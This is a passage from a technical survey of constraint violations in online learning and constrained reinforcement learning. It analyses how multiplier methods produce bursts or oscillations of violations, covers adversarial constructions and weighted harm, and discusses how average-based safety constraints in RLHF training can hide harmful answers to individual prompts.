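$$\left\lfloor \frac{L(k)}{\varepsilon} \right\rfloor \neq \left\lfloor \frac{L(k-1)}{\varepsilon} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In other words, the learner waits until the limit has grown enough to cover another loss of $\varepsilon$ and then plays the worse policy once. Its regret never exceeds the limit. Since the limit grows without end, the learner makes this mistake infinitely often.

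The same argument applies to violations, with $\varepsilon = F$. For $L(t) = \sqrt{t}$, it gives full violations in rounds 1, 4, 9 and 16, as in the early schedule. For $L(t) = \ln t$, the first five full violations fall in rounds 3, 8, 21, 55 and 149, and only 13 occur in the first million rounds. Sinha and Vaze's bound, Sarkar and Sinha's anytime bound and the two-dimensional bound all grow with the length of the run, so none rules out a full violation at an arbitrarily late round.

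The learner in this proof knows the best policy and errs on purpose, which no sensible algorithm would do. But in bandit problems, an algorithm has to keep making mistakes. The better action can look worse at first, as in the unlucky runs that Fan and Glynn studied. Dann and colleagues prove that if an algorithm has any chance of permanently abandoning the worse action, then in some other problem it can abandon the better one, and its expected regret there grows linearly with the number of plays. An algorithm with sublinear expected regret in all such problems must therefore try the worse action infinitely often. A learner that sees the exact constraint function after every round doesn't have to repeat its mistakes for this reason.

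Large violations are guaranteed to stop eventually only if the bound is the same constant for every horizon. If the positive-part sum never exceeds $B$, there are at most $B/F$ full violations in an unlimited run, and the violations must tend to zero. Guo and colleagues have such a bound for a fixed constraint. But even a constant bound doesn't limit how late a large violation can occur. With $B = F$, a learner could satisfy the constraint for a billion rounds and then violate it in full.

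Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same objection to regret bounds and even to guarantees that limit the number of mistakes of every size. An algorithm that meets these guarantees may still choose a very bad policy in some late round. They argue that patients in a clinical trial should receive better and better treatments as the data accumulate, and a limit on total regret does not ensure that the next patient will receive a better treatment.

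## Do the algorithms themselves produce clusters?

The schedules in the last two sections satisfy a bound, but that doesn't show that an algorithm would follow them. Some well-known algorithms do produce long stretches of full violations, usually at the start, because a multiplier begins at or near zero and grows only when the learner violates the constraint.

### How the multiplier builds up

Suppose the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1. In every round the cost is $-x$ and the constraint is $x \leq 0$, so playing 1 minimizes the cost, but only 0 satisfies the constraint. The violation in a round is $x$, so it is at most 1. There is no adversary, since the constraint never changes and the learner has seen it by the end of the first round.

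A simple multiplier method keeps a tally $Q$ of all violations so far, starting from zero. After each round it takes a small step downhill on the combined function

$$-x + \frac{Q}{\sqrt{T}}\,x,$$

whose slope is $Q/\sqrt{T} - 1$. While $Q$ is below $\sqrt{T}$, the slope is negative and every step pushes $x$ toward 1. A learner that starts at 1 adds 1 to the tally per round, so it stays there for $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, or 1,000 in the running example.

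The learner also returns to safety gradually, because the slope is close to zero just after it changes sign. With steps of size $1/\sqrt{T}$, $x$ follows roughly a quarter of a cosine wave down to zero over about 1,570 more rounds, which add another 1,000 to the total violation. The learner then stays at zero for the rest of the run. Its total violation is about 2,000, all in the first 2,600 of a million rounds.

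Sinha and Vaze replace $Q/\sqrt{T}$ with the weight $\lambda e^{\lambda Q}$, which starts at $\lambda$. The learner stays at 1 until this weight reaches 1, which happens when

$$Q = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{T}$ this is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{T}\ln T$, or about 6,900 rounds in the running example. The build-up is longer under the settings in their theorem, which use $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt{T})$ and divide every violation by $2GD$ before adding it to the tally, so a full violation counts as 1/2. The learner then stays at 1 for $4\sqrt{T}\ln(2\sqrt{T})$ rounds, which is about 30,400 in the running example, or more than eight hours at one round per second.

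| Horizon | Rounds at $x = 1$, weight $Q/\sqrt{T}$ | Exponential weight, $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{T}$ | Sinha and Vaze's settings | Share of the run, last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | 2,119 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6,908 | 30,404 | 3% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 92,103 | 396,140 | 0.4% |

Their theorem limits the total violation to about 60,800 over a million rounds, so this burst is half of that limit. The fraction is almost exactly the same at every horizon in the table, because $\ln(2\sqrt{T})$ is half of $\ln(4T)$. The bound is therefore not very loose for this problem, and the average violation does not show the burst at the very beginning.

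Starting from a safe action barely helps, because the algorithm divides each step by the size of past gradients, which makes the first steps very large. From $x = 0$, the learner moves to about 0.71 in the second round and 1 in the third.

A weaker incentive doesn't help much either. If the loss is $-0.1x$, the simple multiplier overcomes it in only 100 rounds, but the exponential weight grows so slowly at first that the learner still plays 1 for about 21,200 rounds.

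The units of the constraint matter more. The constraint $0.01x \leq 0$ has the same safe set as $x \leq 0$, but each round at $x = 1$ adds a hundredth as much to the total violation, and the penalty has a hundredth of the slope. With Sinha and Vaze's settings and the original cost, the learner plays $x = 1$ for all million rounds, and the total violation is 10,000, well within the bound. By the same calculation, the learner stays at $x = 1$ for the whole run if the constraint's slope is below about 0.043. An engineer who rescales a constraint for convenience could therefore turn an eight-hour burst of violations into one that lasts the whole run without contradicting the theorem.

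### The same build-up in the literature

*O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation* (Vaze and Sinha, 2025) gives a similar example to show that the earlier analysis is tight. The actions are the numbers from 1 to $a$, with $a > 2$. The cost is $cx^2$ for a large constant $c$, so smaller numbers have lower cost, but every safe action lies between $a/2$ and $a$. The cost and constraint are the same in every round, and the constraint has a slope of at most 1.

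The learner starts below $a/2$, where every action is a violation. Until the weight on the constraint reaches at least $c$, the cost has the stronger slope and keeps the learner there. The exponential weight reaches $c$ only after a total violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. Vaze and Sinha state this as a result about the total, but their proof also shows that the violations occur in consecutive rounds, starting with the first. They add that most earlier algorithms have the same weakness, because those algorithms treat the constraint as another cost to reduce on average and ignore the shape of the safe set.

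During the violations, the learner's cost is lower than the safe action's. In the example with cost $-x$, it is lower by 1 per round, so the learner's regret is about −30,400 by the end of the burst. Because a regret bound is only an upper limit, regret this negative counts as excellent performance. Someone monitoring only the cost would see the learner's best results in the rounds where it breaks the constraint.

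Sinha and Vaze's proof depends on the same link. With $\Phi(Q) = e^{\lambda Q} - 1$, and with costs and constraints in their scaled units, they show that

$$\Phi(Q) + \text{Regret}_t \leq \Phi'(Q)\sqrt{t} + \sqrt{t}.$$

With their choice of $\lambda$, the total can become large only if regret becomes very negative. For strongly convex costs, which curve upward at least as fast as some parabola, they use a different penalty and prove that the total is only of order $\log T$ if regret is not negative.

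That other penalty also shortens the build-up. It weights the constraint by $2Q$ and the cost by $8G^2\ln(Te)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ measures the curvature of the cost. If we replace the cost in the example with $\tfrac{1}{2}(2-x)^2$, which still pulls the learner toward 1 and has $\alpha = 1$ and $G = 2$, the penalty starts to move a learner at $x = 1$ after about 237 rounds.

The burst still occurs when the settings don't depend on the horizon. The 2026 algorithm of Yu and colleagues runs without knowing $T$, but it also starts its tally at zero, and in every round it subtracts a positive correction that keeps the tally stable. Their settings for randomly drawn constraints cover a fixed constraint as a special case. In the example, a learner that starts at 1 stays there for at least 6,850 rounds, even if the correction is ignored. Because the algorithm doesn't use $T$, the burst is equally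 long in every run long enough to contain it. It takes up more than two thirds of a run of 10,000 rounds, but a negligible part of a run of a billion.

These calculations use a problem in which cost and constraint conflict in every round. In practice, where violations can occur may depend on the data. Sinha and Vaze tested their algorithm on 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The learner had to predict each transaction's label, and the constraint required it to assign high probability to fraud whenever fraud occurred. Legitimate transactions could not violate this constraint, so all violations occurred in at most 0.17% of the rounds. The cumulative violation grew sublinearly, as expected, even though the model was a neural network and the convexity assumption did not hold. If the frauds had been clustered in time, violations could have occurred only within those clusters.

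### Restarts bring the burst back

The doubling trick sets the tally back to zero at the start of each phase. In the example with cost $-x$, every restart therefore produces a new burst. With Sinha and Vaze's settings, the later phases look like this:

| First round of the phase | Length of the phase | Rounds at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 6,400 |
| 131,072 | 131,072 | 9,500 |
| 262,144 | 262,144 | 14,200 |
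| 524,288 | 524,288 | 21,100 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 31,200 |

The learner plays at or near zero for almost 250,000 rounds before round 524,288 and then violates the constraint in full for 21,100 rounds, even though the constraint has not changed and the learner had already found the safe action. By round 1,048,575, this burst and the earlier ones add up to about 63,600 full violations, compared with about 31,200 for a single run planned for that length.

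These late bursts resemble those an anytime bound permits, but here an ordinary algorithm produces them on a one-variable problem. Sarkar and Sinha likewise attribute the doubling trick's poor performance in practice to its multiple restarts.

Keeping the last safe action through a restart would gain only two rounds in this example, because the step sizes also reset and the learner moves straight back to 1. Keeping the tally would help more, but the standard argument for the doubling trick applies the original theorem to each phase separately, and that theorem assumes the tally starts empty. Any other event that clears the tally, such as a reboot or a software update, would have the same effect as a planned restart.

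### Remembering the constraints instead

The build-up happens because the multiplier method stores only a number for how much violation has accumulated, not which actions were unsafe. The projection method described earlier, which Vaze and Sinha introduced, stores the constraints themselves and plays only actions that satisfy every constraint so far.

In the example, this learner may play 1 in the first round. It then sees the constraint $x \leq 0$, which leaves 0 as the only action, so it plays 0 for the rest of the run. The total violation is at most 1, compared with about 30,400 from the burst under the exponential weight.

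The same reasoning applies to every one-variable problem. The actions that satisfy all constraints so far form an interval, and the learner always starts a round inside it. If a new constraint leaves the action at a distance $r$ from the nearest safe point, the interval shrinks by at least $r$. The interval starts with length at most $D$, so these distances add up to at most $D$, and the total violation is at most $GD$.

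Vaze and Sinha prove a limit of $d^{3/2}GD$ in $d$ dimensions if the safe sets are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A violation at distance $r$ shortens the box by at least $r/\sqrt{d}$ along some axis, and each of the $d$ axes can lose at most $D$. In three dimensions, the limit is about $5GD$ for any horizon. Vaze and Sinha prove the same limit for spheres.

Safe sets of other shapes can shrink much less after each violation. For these, Vaze and Sinha propose an algorithm called Switch, which starts with the projection method and changes to the algorithm by Sinha and Vaze if the total violation becomes too large. This protects the bound on the total, but if the second algorithm starts with an empty tally, the learner could enter a new build-up in the middle of the run, just after a period with unusually many violations.

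The projection method also needs more computation than Sinha and Vaze's learner, which computes two gradients per round and projects onto the fixed action set. If that set is a box, projecting means cutting off each coordinate at its limits. The projection method has to find the nearest point in the intersection of all constraints so far, an optimization problem that can grow with every round. With linear constraints in ten dimensions, it may have to store 11 million numbers after a million rounds and solve a problem with a million inequalities. Balasundaram and colleagues list the work per round as "projection" for both methods, although the methods project onto very different sets. The extra work is small when the constraint never changes or the safe sets are boxes, because the intersection stays simple.

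The projection method also needs the environment to reveal the whole constraint function or the whole safe set, whereas Sinha and Vaze's learner needs only the value and slope of the constraint at the action it played. For a single fixed constraint, Hutchinson and Alizadeh show that this information is enough to meet the constraint in every round, with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

Keeping every reported constraint can also be a weakness of the projection method. If a faulty sensor reports a constraint that does not exist, the method enforces it for the rest of the run. Two contradictory reports can leave no permitted action.

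### The worst total comes from tiny violations

Projection removes the opening burst, but an adversary can still make the total violation grow, as in the July 2026 construction of Balasundaram and colleagues. The violations are so small because of the construction's geometry. In two dimensions, the action set is a disk. The adversary draws about $\sqrt{T}$ circles inside it, each slightly smaller than the last, until the radius has halved, and marks about $T^{1/4}$ points on each circle. The learner starts at the first point of the outermost circle.

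At the start of each phase, the environment reveals a straight-line constraint that touches the next smaller circle. The line cuts off a thin cap of the disk that contains the learner's current point but no other marked point on the current circle. The learner projects back onto the line. For the rest of the phase, the costs move it sideways to the next marked point, along a path that meets all constraints so far. When the learner has visited all the marked points on one circle, it moves inward to the next circle.

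Ignoring constant factors, a run of a million rounds has 1,000 circles with about 32 points each, and each point accounts for one phase and one violation.

| | July 2026 construction, two dimensions | Opening burst, Sinha and Vaze's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in violation | about 31,600 | about 30,400 at $x = 1$ |
| Size of each violation | 1/4,000 of the cap | the full cap |
| Consecutive violations | never two in a row | all of them |
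| Total, in units of the cap | about 8 | about 30,400 |

The two runs break the constraint in similar numbers of rounds, but they would look very different to an operator. A safety margin of 0.025% of the cap would absorb every violation in the first run.

In higher dimensions $d$, the construction has fewer and larger violations. Each violation is of order $T^{-1/d}$, and each phase has length of order $T^{(d-1)/(2d)}$. However, the constants in the general proof shrink so fast with the dimension that, in ten dimensions, the construction as written would not fit into any realistic run.

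The total violation is large in this construction because the environment removes only a little of the safe set each time. A large violation would use up much more of the set and leave less room for later violations. An adversary maximizing the total therefore has to keep each violation small, and would use a different strategy to cause a single very large one.

### A violation at a chosen round

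An environment can force a large violation at any round $\tau$ it likes. Suppose the actions are again the numbers from 0 to 1, and every action is safe until round $\tau$. The environment then flips a coin to choose $e = 0$ or $e = 1$ and reveals the constraint $|x - e| \leq 0$, which it repeats in all later rounds. A learner that plays $x$ in round $\tau$ has an expected violation of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - x) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

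This is half the cap for every $x$, so neither a better algorithm nor randomized actions can change it. Having no violations before $\tau$ doesn't change it either, because the earlier rounds contain no information about the coin. The sequence satisfies the standard assumptions because $e$ is safe in every round.

If the environment knows what the learner will play, it can cause a much larger single violation. Against the projection method, it can use the cost $-x$ for 499,999 rounds, which moves the learner to 1, and then reveal the constraint $x \leq 0$. The violation in round 500,000 is then 1, the full cap, and the learner can be safe in every other round. The total is also 1, about an eighth of the total in the July construction, but the violation in round 500,000 is 4,000 times as large as any violation there.

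Sinha and Vaze use the same kind of surprise in their lower bound for all algorithms. Their action set is a box in $d$ dimensions with sides of length $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its diameter is 1. In each of $d$ rounds, the environment constrains one new coordinate, randomly requiring it to be in either the lowest or the highest quarter of its range. Any learner has an expected violation of at least $1/(8\sqrt{d})$ per round, so its expected total is at least $\sqrt{d}/8$. The costs depend on the same random choices, which forces regret of the same size.

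The total reaches order $\sqrt{T}$ only if the number of dimensions, $d$, is at least the number of rounds. With 100 dimensions, the guaranteed total is 1.25, made up of 100 violations of 0.0125 each. The proof places these violations at the start of the run, but the argument works for any other $d$ rounds. The environment could force them consecutively in the middle of a long safe period, or spread them over years.

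All these surprises require a constraint that changes abruptly. If the limit on $x$ can move by at most 0.001 per round and the learner knows its current position, a learner that stays 0.001 inside the limit will also be safe in the next round. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) proves that zero violation is possible when constraints change slowly. It compares the learner with the best safe action of each round, a harder benchmark than a single fixed action. For convex costs, the better of its two regret bounds is of order $(V_f + V_g)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$, where $V_f$ and $V_g$ measure how much the costs and constraints change over the run. If $V_f + V_g = 100$ over a million rounds, the bound is about 46,000, ignoring constants. The learner also needs a safe action to start from, because the environment could otherwise choose $\tau = 1$.

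## Where do violations fall in constrained reinforcement learning?

In the one-variable example, the burst of violations ended permanently once the weight on the constraint was large enough, unless a restart cleared the tally. In reinforcement learning, this weight (the multiplier) usually falls again during safe periods, so bursts of violations can recur.

The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). The learner moves between states, and its action in each state affects the reward, the safety cost and the next state. It plays one policy per episode, and the policy's expected total cost over the episode must stay within a limit $d$. Each episode counts as one round.

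### Why the multiplier swings back and forth

The most common algorithms are *primal-dual* methods, which update the policy and the multiplier in turn. The policy update increases the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. If the policy in episode $k$ has expected cost $J_k$, the multiplier then becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(\lambda_k + K_I(J_k - d),\, 0\bigr),$$

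where $K_I$ is a step size. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that control engineers know this rule as *integral control*, because the multiplier is a running sum of past errors. A heater with such a controller keeps gaining power until the room reaches the target temperature. It is then at its strongest just when it should ease off, and the room overheats.

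The multiplier has the same problem. It grows as long as the cost is above the limit and peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The large multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit, and the policy earns less reward than it safely could. The multiplier shrinks until the cost is back at the limit, but by then it is too small to stop the cost from rising further.

A simplified model in continuous time shows the effect on the two sums. Let $y$ be the excess of the cost over the limit, negative when there is slack, and let $\lambda^*$ be the multiplier that exactly balances reward and cost. Suppose

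$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -b(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = K_I\,y,$$

where $b$ measures how strongly the policy responds. If the cost starts at the limit and the multiplier at zero, then

$$y(t) = \lambda^*\sqrt{b/K_I}\;\sin\bigl(\sqrt{bK_I}\,t\bigr).$$

This oscillation never dies out. With $\lambda^* = 1$ and $b = K_I = 0.01$, the largest violation is 1, and each 628-round cycle has 314 consecutive rounds in violation. Over a million rounds, the positive-part sum is about 318,000, but the cancelling sum never exceeds 200.

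The cancelling sum stays small because the multiplier records it. Each update raises the multiplier by at least $K_I(J_k - d)$, so if the multiplier starts at zero,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(J_k - d) \leq \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{K_I}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded during a run, so does the sum of violations in which costs below the limit cancel costs above it. This is true however far the cost rises above the limit in each cycle.

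Real learning problems often have some natural damping, so the oscillation may fade. Stooke and colleagues add more damping by making the multiplier respond to the current excess as well as the accumulated one. In the simplified model, adding the current excess itself to the multiplier lowers the first peak from 1 to about 0.55, and each later peak is less than 3% of the one before. The positive-part sum is then about 120, no matter how long the run lasts.

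### Zero regret with half the episodes unsafe

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues tested whether such oscillations occur in a learning problem small enough to analyze exactly. They call the cancelling sum *weak regret* and the positive-part sum *strong regret*, and apply both to the reward and the constraint.

Müller and colleagues open with an example that has the same pattern as Aggarwal's alternating sequence, where every second episode is unsafe and weak regret is zero. The rewards also cancel, because the unsafe policy earns more than the best safe policy and the overly cautious one earns less. Müller and colleagues argue that this cancellation can occur in actual runs and is not only a gap in the proofs, because the standard primal-dual method oscillates. The average of its policies converges to a good solution, but its current policy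 may not.

For the experiment, they generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions, five steps per episode and one constraint. They made the constraint conflict with the reward, because when both are random and independent, a good policy often meets the constraint anyway, which leaves no conflict to cause oscillation. This choice favors oscillation, but it seems fair, since engineers mostly add constraints where the reward would otherwise encourage unsafe behavior, such as a delivery vehicle cutting across the sidewalk when it is rewarded for speed.

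Müller and colleagues tried six settings per algorithm, averaged five runs of 4,000 episodes for each setting, and reported the setting with the lowest strong regret, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results. The standard method's average error shrank during the run, but its policies kept swinging between unsafe and overly cautious. Müller and colleagues write that it "keeps violating the constraints indefinitely". Runs of 4,000 episodes cannot establish that, but no theorem guarantees that this method's oscillations will stop.

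The multiplier inequality explains why the average looked so good. Müller and colleagues capped the multiplier at 6, which was high enough not to affect the results, and used step sizes between 0.05 and 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the cancelling sum can be at most 60 over the whole run, or 0.015 per episode, apart from estimation errors. A single violation could in principle be as large as 5.

Judging by weak regret would have led to the wrong choice of algorithm. The standard method had lower weak regret than the corrected version that Müller and colleagues propose, even though only the corrected version settled down. Even the standard method's strong regret at first seemed to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. That method's persistent swings were visible only in the plot of individual episodes.

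The corrected method adds a term that rewards randomness in the policy and a term that keeps the multiplier small. With step size $\eta$ and regularization strength $\tau$, the multiplier shrinks by a fraction $\eta\tau$ in every update before the new error is added. Old violations therefore gradually lose their effect on the multiplier, and the oscillations shrink. The added terms also introduce a small bias, because the method converges to the solution of a slightly different problem. The proof uses a smaller $\tau$ for longer runs to reduce this bias.

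Müller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the strong regret of this method over $K$ episodes is at most of order $K^{0.93}$ for both reward and constraint. It was the first efficient primal-dual method with a sublinear guarantee of this kind. But the bound on average regret falls very slowly. Ignoring constants, $K^{0.93}$ is about 380,000 for a million episodes, or 0.38 per episode, and halving that average takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. The standard method has a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$, but only on weak regret. Methods based on linear programming achieve $\sqrt{K}$ for strong regret too, but they need more computation, which makes them hard to use on large problems.

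In the experiment, the corrected method did much better than expected from its theorem, but Müller and colleagues chose its settings by trial and error. With the settings from the proof, the advantage would have taken many more episodes to appear. The method also doesn't avoid all violations, because in an unknown CMDP with no further assumptions, a learner can find out that an action is unsafe only by trying it.

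### Overshoot in simulated robots

Larger problems show similar oscillations. Stooke and colleagues used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. With the standard multiplier, they saw oscillations or a slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments. In one task, a four-legged robot with twelve joints had to press buttons with a cost limit of 200 per episode. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, and the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as the theory of integral control predicts.

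Some of the delay arises because existing convergence proofs required the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that the learner may therefore play many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

A faster multiplier helped up to a point. When Stooke and colleagues increased $K_I$, the waves became shorter and lower and eventually disappeared, but at $K_I = 0.1$ the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot learned less. Müller and colleagues found that a larger step size made the waves more frequent but not lower. The simplified model accounts for both findings because the height of the waves depends on the ratio $b/K_I$. Stooke and colleagues changed only $K_I$, so the ratio fell as $K_I$ rose. Müller and colleagues used one step size for the policy and the multiplier, so $b$ and $K_I$ rose together and the ratio stayed the same.

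Adding a term that responds to the current excess removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of $K_I$ while keeping rewards high. The positive-part sum over training was lower with this term for every $K_I$ below 0.1 in the four environments where Stooke and colleagues compared it. They also tested a term that responds to rising cost, which can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit. In the button task, this term removed the overshoot. The three terms together form a *PID controller* (proportional, integral, derivative).

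Units matter here too, as in the one-variable example. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best safe policy unchanged, but the multiplier must then grow ten times as large to balance them. Stooke and colleagues found that training behaved as if they had divided the controller's settings by ten. They corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient.

These remedies have not solved the problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that a slow multiplier lets the policy violate its constraints. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a widely recognized problem even with a single multiplier, and argues that using a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state makes it worse.

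### What "up to 74%" covers

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) proposed using another controller, *active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC). ADRC treats everything that moves the cost unexpectedly, such as noise or a change in the policy, as one disturbance. It estimates this disturbance during training and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. PID control is a special case of ADRC.

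The method also changes when the learner may violate the constraint. It follows a target that starts at the current cost and smoothly approaches the limit. If the cost starts above the limit and is not yet changing, the permitted excess after time $t$ is the initial excess multiplied by $(1 + c_r t)e^{-c_r t}$, where $c_r$ sets the speed. With $c_r = 0.1$, about 4% of the initial excess remains at $t = 50$. The method allows violations at the start of training to avoid larger swings later, which is sensible in a simulator but less so for a robot learning among people.

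Zhang and colleagues tested three simulated agents (a car, a racing car and a four-legged "ant") on four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing buttons, pushing a box and driving in a circle. They compared ADRC with the classical multiplier and PID control, combining each with four standard learning algorithms. The main comparisons used five random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode. The *violation rate* is the share of training episodes with a total cost above 25.

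The constraint limits only the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed a cost of 25 in many episodes. A high violation rate therefore does not always mean that the multiplier has failed.

The abstract reports reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate and 89% in the size of violations. Both figures match a single comparison between PID control and ADRC, using the learning algorithm PPO on the racing car's goal task with one controller setting at 0.01. The violation rate falls from 79.25% with PID to 20.43% with ADRC, and the reported size falls from 23.88 to 2.50. Zhang and colleagues give no spread across seeds for this comparison. An appendix table lists the same ADRC results under a different algorithm and task. For PPO on the car's goal task, it gives 23.83% and 4.29, which would make the reductions 70% and 82%.

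The "size" probably also differs from its definition. Zhang and colleagues define it as the average excess in the episodes that exceed the limit. If PID's 23.88 covered only those episodes, the average cost could be at most $25 + 0.7925 \times 23.88 = 43.9$, but they report 46.44. The numbers do fit an average over *all* episodes, with safe ones counted as zero. In that case, the 89% reflects both fewer and smaller violations, and the average excess in a violating episode fell from about 30 to about 12, or by 59%.

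The five-seed results for PPO give a better idea of the typical gain. In this table, the excess is the reported size.

| Task | Violation rate, classical | Violation rate, PID | Violation rate, ADRC | Excess, PID | Excess, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 90% | 85% | 50% | 45.3 | 14.8 |
| Car, circle | 47% | 53% | 21% | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| Racing car, goal | 81% | 72% | 47% | 27.1 | 12.3 |
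| Racing car, box | 58% | 71% | 47% | 28.2 | 12.5 |

Compared with PID, ADRC lowers the violation rate by 33% to 60% and the excess by 37% to 67%, but between a fifth and a half of the training episodes still exceed the limit. Results also vary widely across seeds. On the racing car's goal task, the standard deviation is 25 percentage points for PID and 22 for ADRC.

ADRC's advantage varies with the task and the learning algorithm. On a simulated hopping robot, ADRC cut the violation rate from 39% to 0.9% with the algorithm TRPO, a larger reduction than the one in the abstract. With DDPG on the car's circle task, however, its violation rate was 52%, compared with 40% for PID. ADRC also did worse than PID with PPO on the car's box task when Zhang and colleagues set one of the controller's parameters to 1. In that case, 86% of episodes had violations, compared with 67% for PID.

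All these rates are averages over a whole training run. A rate of 50% could come from an unsafe first half followed by a safe second half, or from oscillation between safe and unsafe behavior that continues to the end. A single run's cost curve would distinguish the two, but published curves usually average several seeds, which flattens the oscillations if they peak at different times in different runs.

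Violations can continue after training ends. When Zhang and colleagues tested trained policies on a simulated swimming robot, ADRC policies exceeded the limit in 14% of episodes with PPO and 12% with TRPO, compared with 28% and 38% for PID. They leave tests on physical robots to future work.

### Averaging over prompts instead of time

Cancellation also occurs when developers train language models to be both helpful and harmless. *Safe RLHF* (2023), an influential method, scores each answer for harm and requires the *average* score over prompts and answers to stay below a limit. The paper acknowledges that it is difficult to guarantee safety for every possible answer, and uses the average as a workable substitute. The sum runs over prompts rather than time, so a very cautious answer to one person can offset a harmful answer to another.

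Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) called this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and measured it on Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model. They counted an answer as unsafe if its harm score was above zero. After training with Safe RLHF, the model's average harm score on the test prompts was −6.92, below the limit of zero, but 23% of its answers were still unsafe. Peng and colleagues then replaced the average with a penalty on the positive part of each score, an idea they took from Guo and colleagues' work on hard constraints. The share of unsafe answers fell to 9%, and the model was slightly more helpful than before safety training.

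The model that scored the answers in this test also guided the training, which could make both methods look safer than they are. When GPT-4 judged answers to a partly different set of prompts, it rated 54% of the Safe RLHF model's answers unsafe, compared with 31% for the new method. Both rates are much higher than those from the scoring model, but the new method still has the lower rate.

Peng and colleagues started another experiment with a model that already met the average constraint, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, because the constraint was already satisfied, but training with the per-answer penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers.

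In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) tried to remove large violations by tightening the limit on the average for a model that ranks search results. The large violations remained because the model met the tighter limit by doing even better on easy examples. Using a separate multiplier for each training example worked better. In a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average constraint value over the worst 5% of test examples was 0.31 with an average constraint and 0.09 with individual constraints.

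The individual constraints also reduced helpfulness less. At a 100% refusal rate on harmful test prompts, the model's score on a standard helpfulness test fell by 5%, compared with 9% for the average constraint and the other methods tested. A single multiplier has to be large enough for the hardest prompts, and it then applies just as strongly to prompts that don't need it.

These experiments do not measure when harmful answers occur. In real use, prompts rarely arrive in random order. If a model's harmful answers concentrate on one topic, a person who asks about that topic all afternoon could receive several in a row, even while the average over all users stays within the limit.

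## What if some rounds matter far more than others?

The positive-part sum treats a violation of a given size the same way in every round, but the harm it does can vary enormously. A power line that carries 5% too much current on a mild night gets slightly warmer, while the same overload in a heat wave might start a fire. To account for this, let each round have a weight $w_t$, the harm per unit of violation in that round. The total harm is then

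$$H = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t v_t.$$

### The worst weighted harm

Shifting some violation from a round with a low weight to one with a high weight leaves the total unchanged and increases the harm. The worst schedule therefore puts full violations in the heaviest rounds until it uses up the bound. If $B/F$ is a whole number, the worst harm is

$$H_{\max} = F \times \bigl(\text{sum of the } B/F \text{ largest weights}\bigr).$$

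Suppose that 500 of the million rounds in the running example have a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1. The bound of 1,000 permits full violations in all 500 heavy rounds and in 500 ordinary rounds, for a total harm of 500,000 + 500 = 500,500. That is about a third of the harm from violating the constraint in full in every round, yet the average violation is still 0.001. If the 1,000 full violations fell in random rounds instead, the expected harm would be about 1,500.

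An anytime bound of $\sqrt{t}$ limits the learner to 22 full violations if the heavy rounds are the first 500 of the run. It gives no protection if they are 500 consecutive rounds after round 249,500, because by then it permits 500 full violations in a row.

If no weight exceeds some fixed $W$, the harm is at most $WB$, so the average harm still tends to zero, as the average violation does. The average harm may not tend to zero if the weights grow with the length of the run. For example, if $B = \sqrt{T}$ and $\sqrt{T}$ rounds have weight $\sqrt{T}$, those rounds can cause harm of up to $T$, an average of 1 over all $T$ rounds, however large $T$ is.

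### Why violations may fall in the heavy rounds

Violations are often related to the weights, in which case the expected harm of 1,500 is not a fair estimate. The projection method, for example, can violate only a constraint that it has not seen before. At a chemical plant, new constraints tend to appear when a pump fails or a storm arrives, which is also when mistakes do the most harm. In Sinha and Vaze's test on card transactions, the learner could break the constraint only in rounds where a fraud occurred, and those were the rounds that mattered.

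A learner that can predict the next constraint is more likely to avoid this. *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024) proves a violation bound that grows with the square root of the cumulative prediction error, up to logarithmic factors. If the predictions were perfect except for an error of 1 in each of the 500 heavy rounds, the bound would be about 22 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants. The worst harm would fall to about 22,400, although all of it could still occur in the heavy rounds. Sarkar and Sinha object that such extensions need parameters such as error bounds in advance, and those are hard to supply for an emergency.

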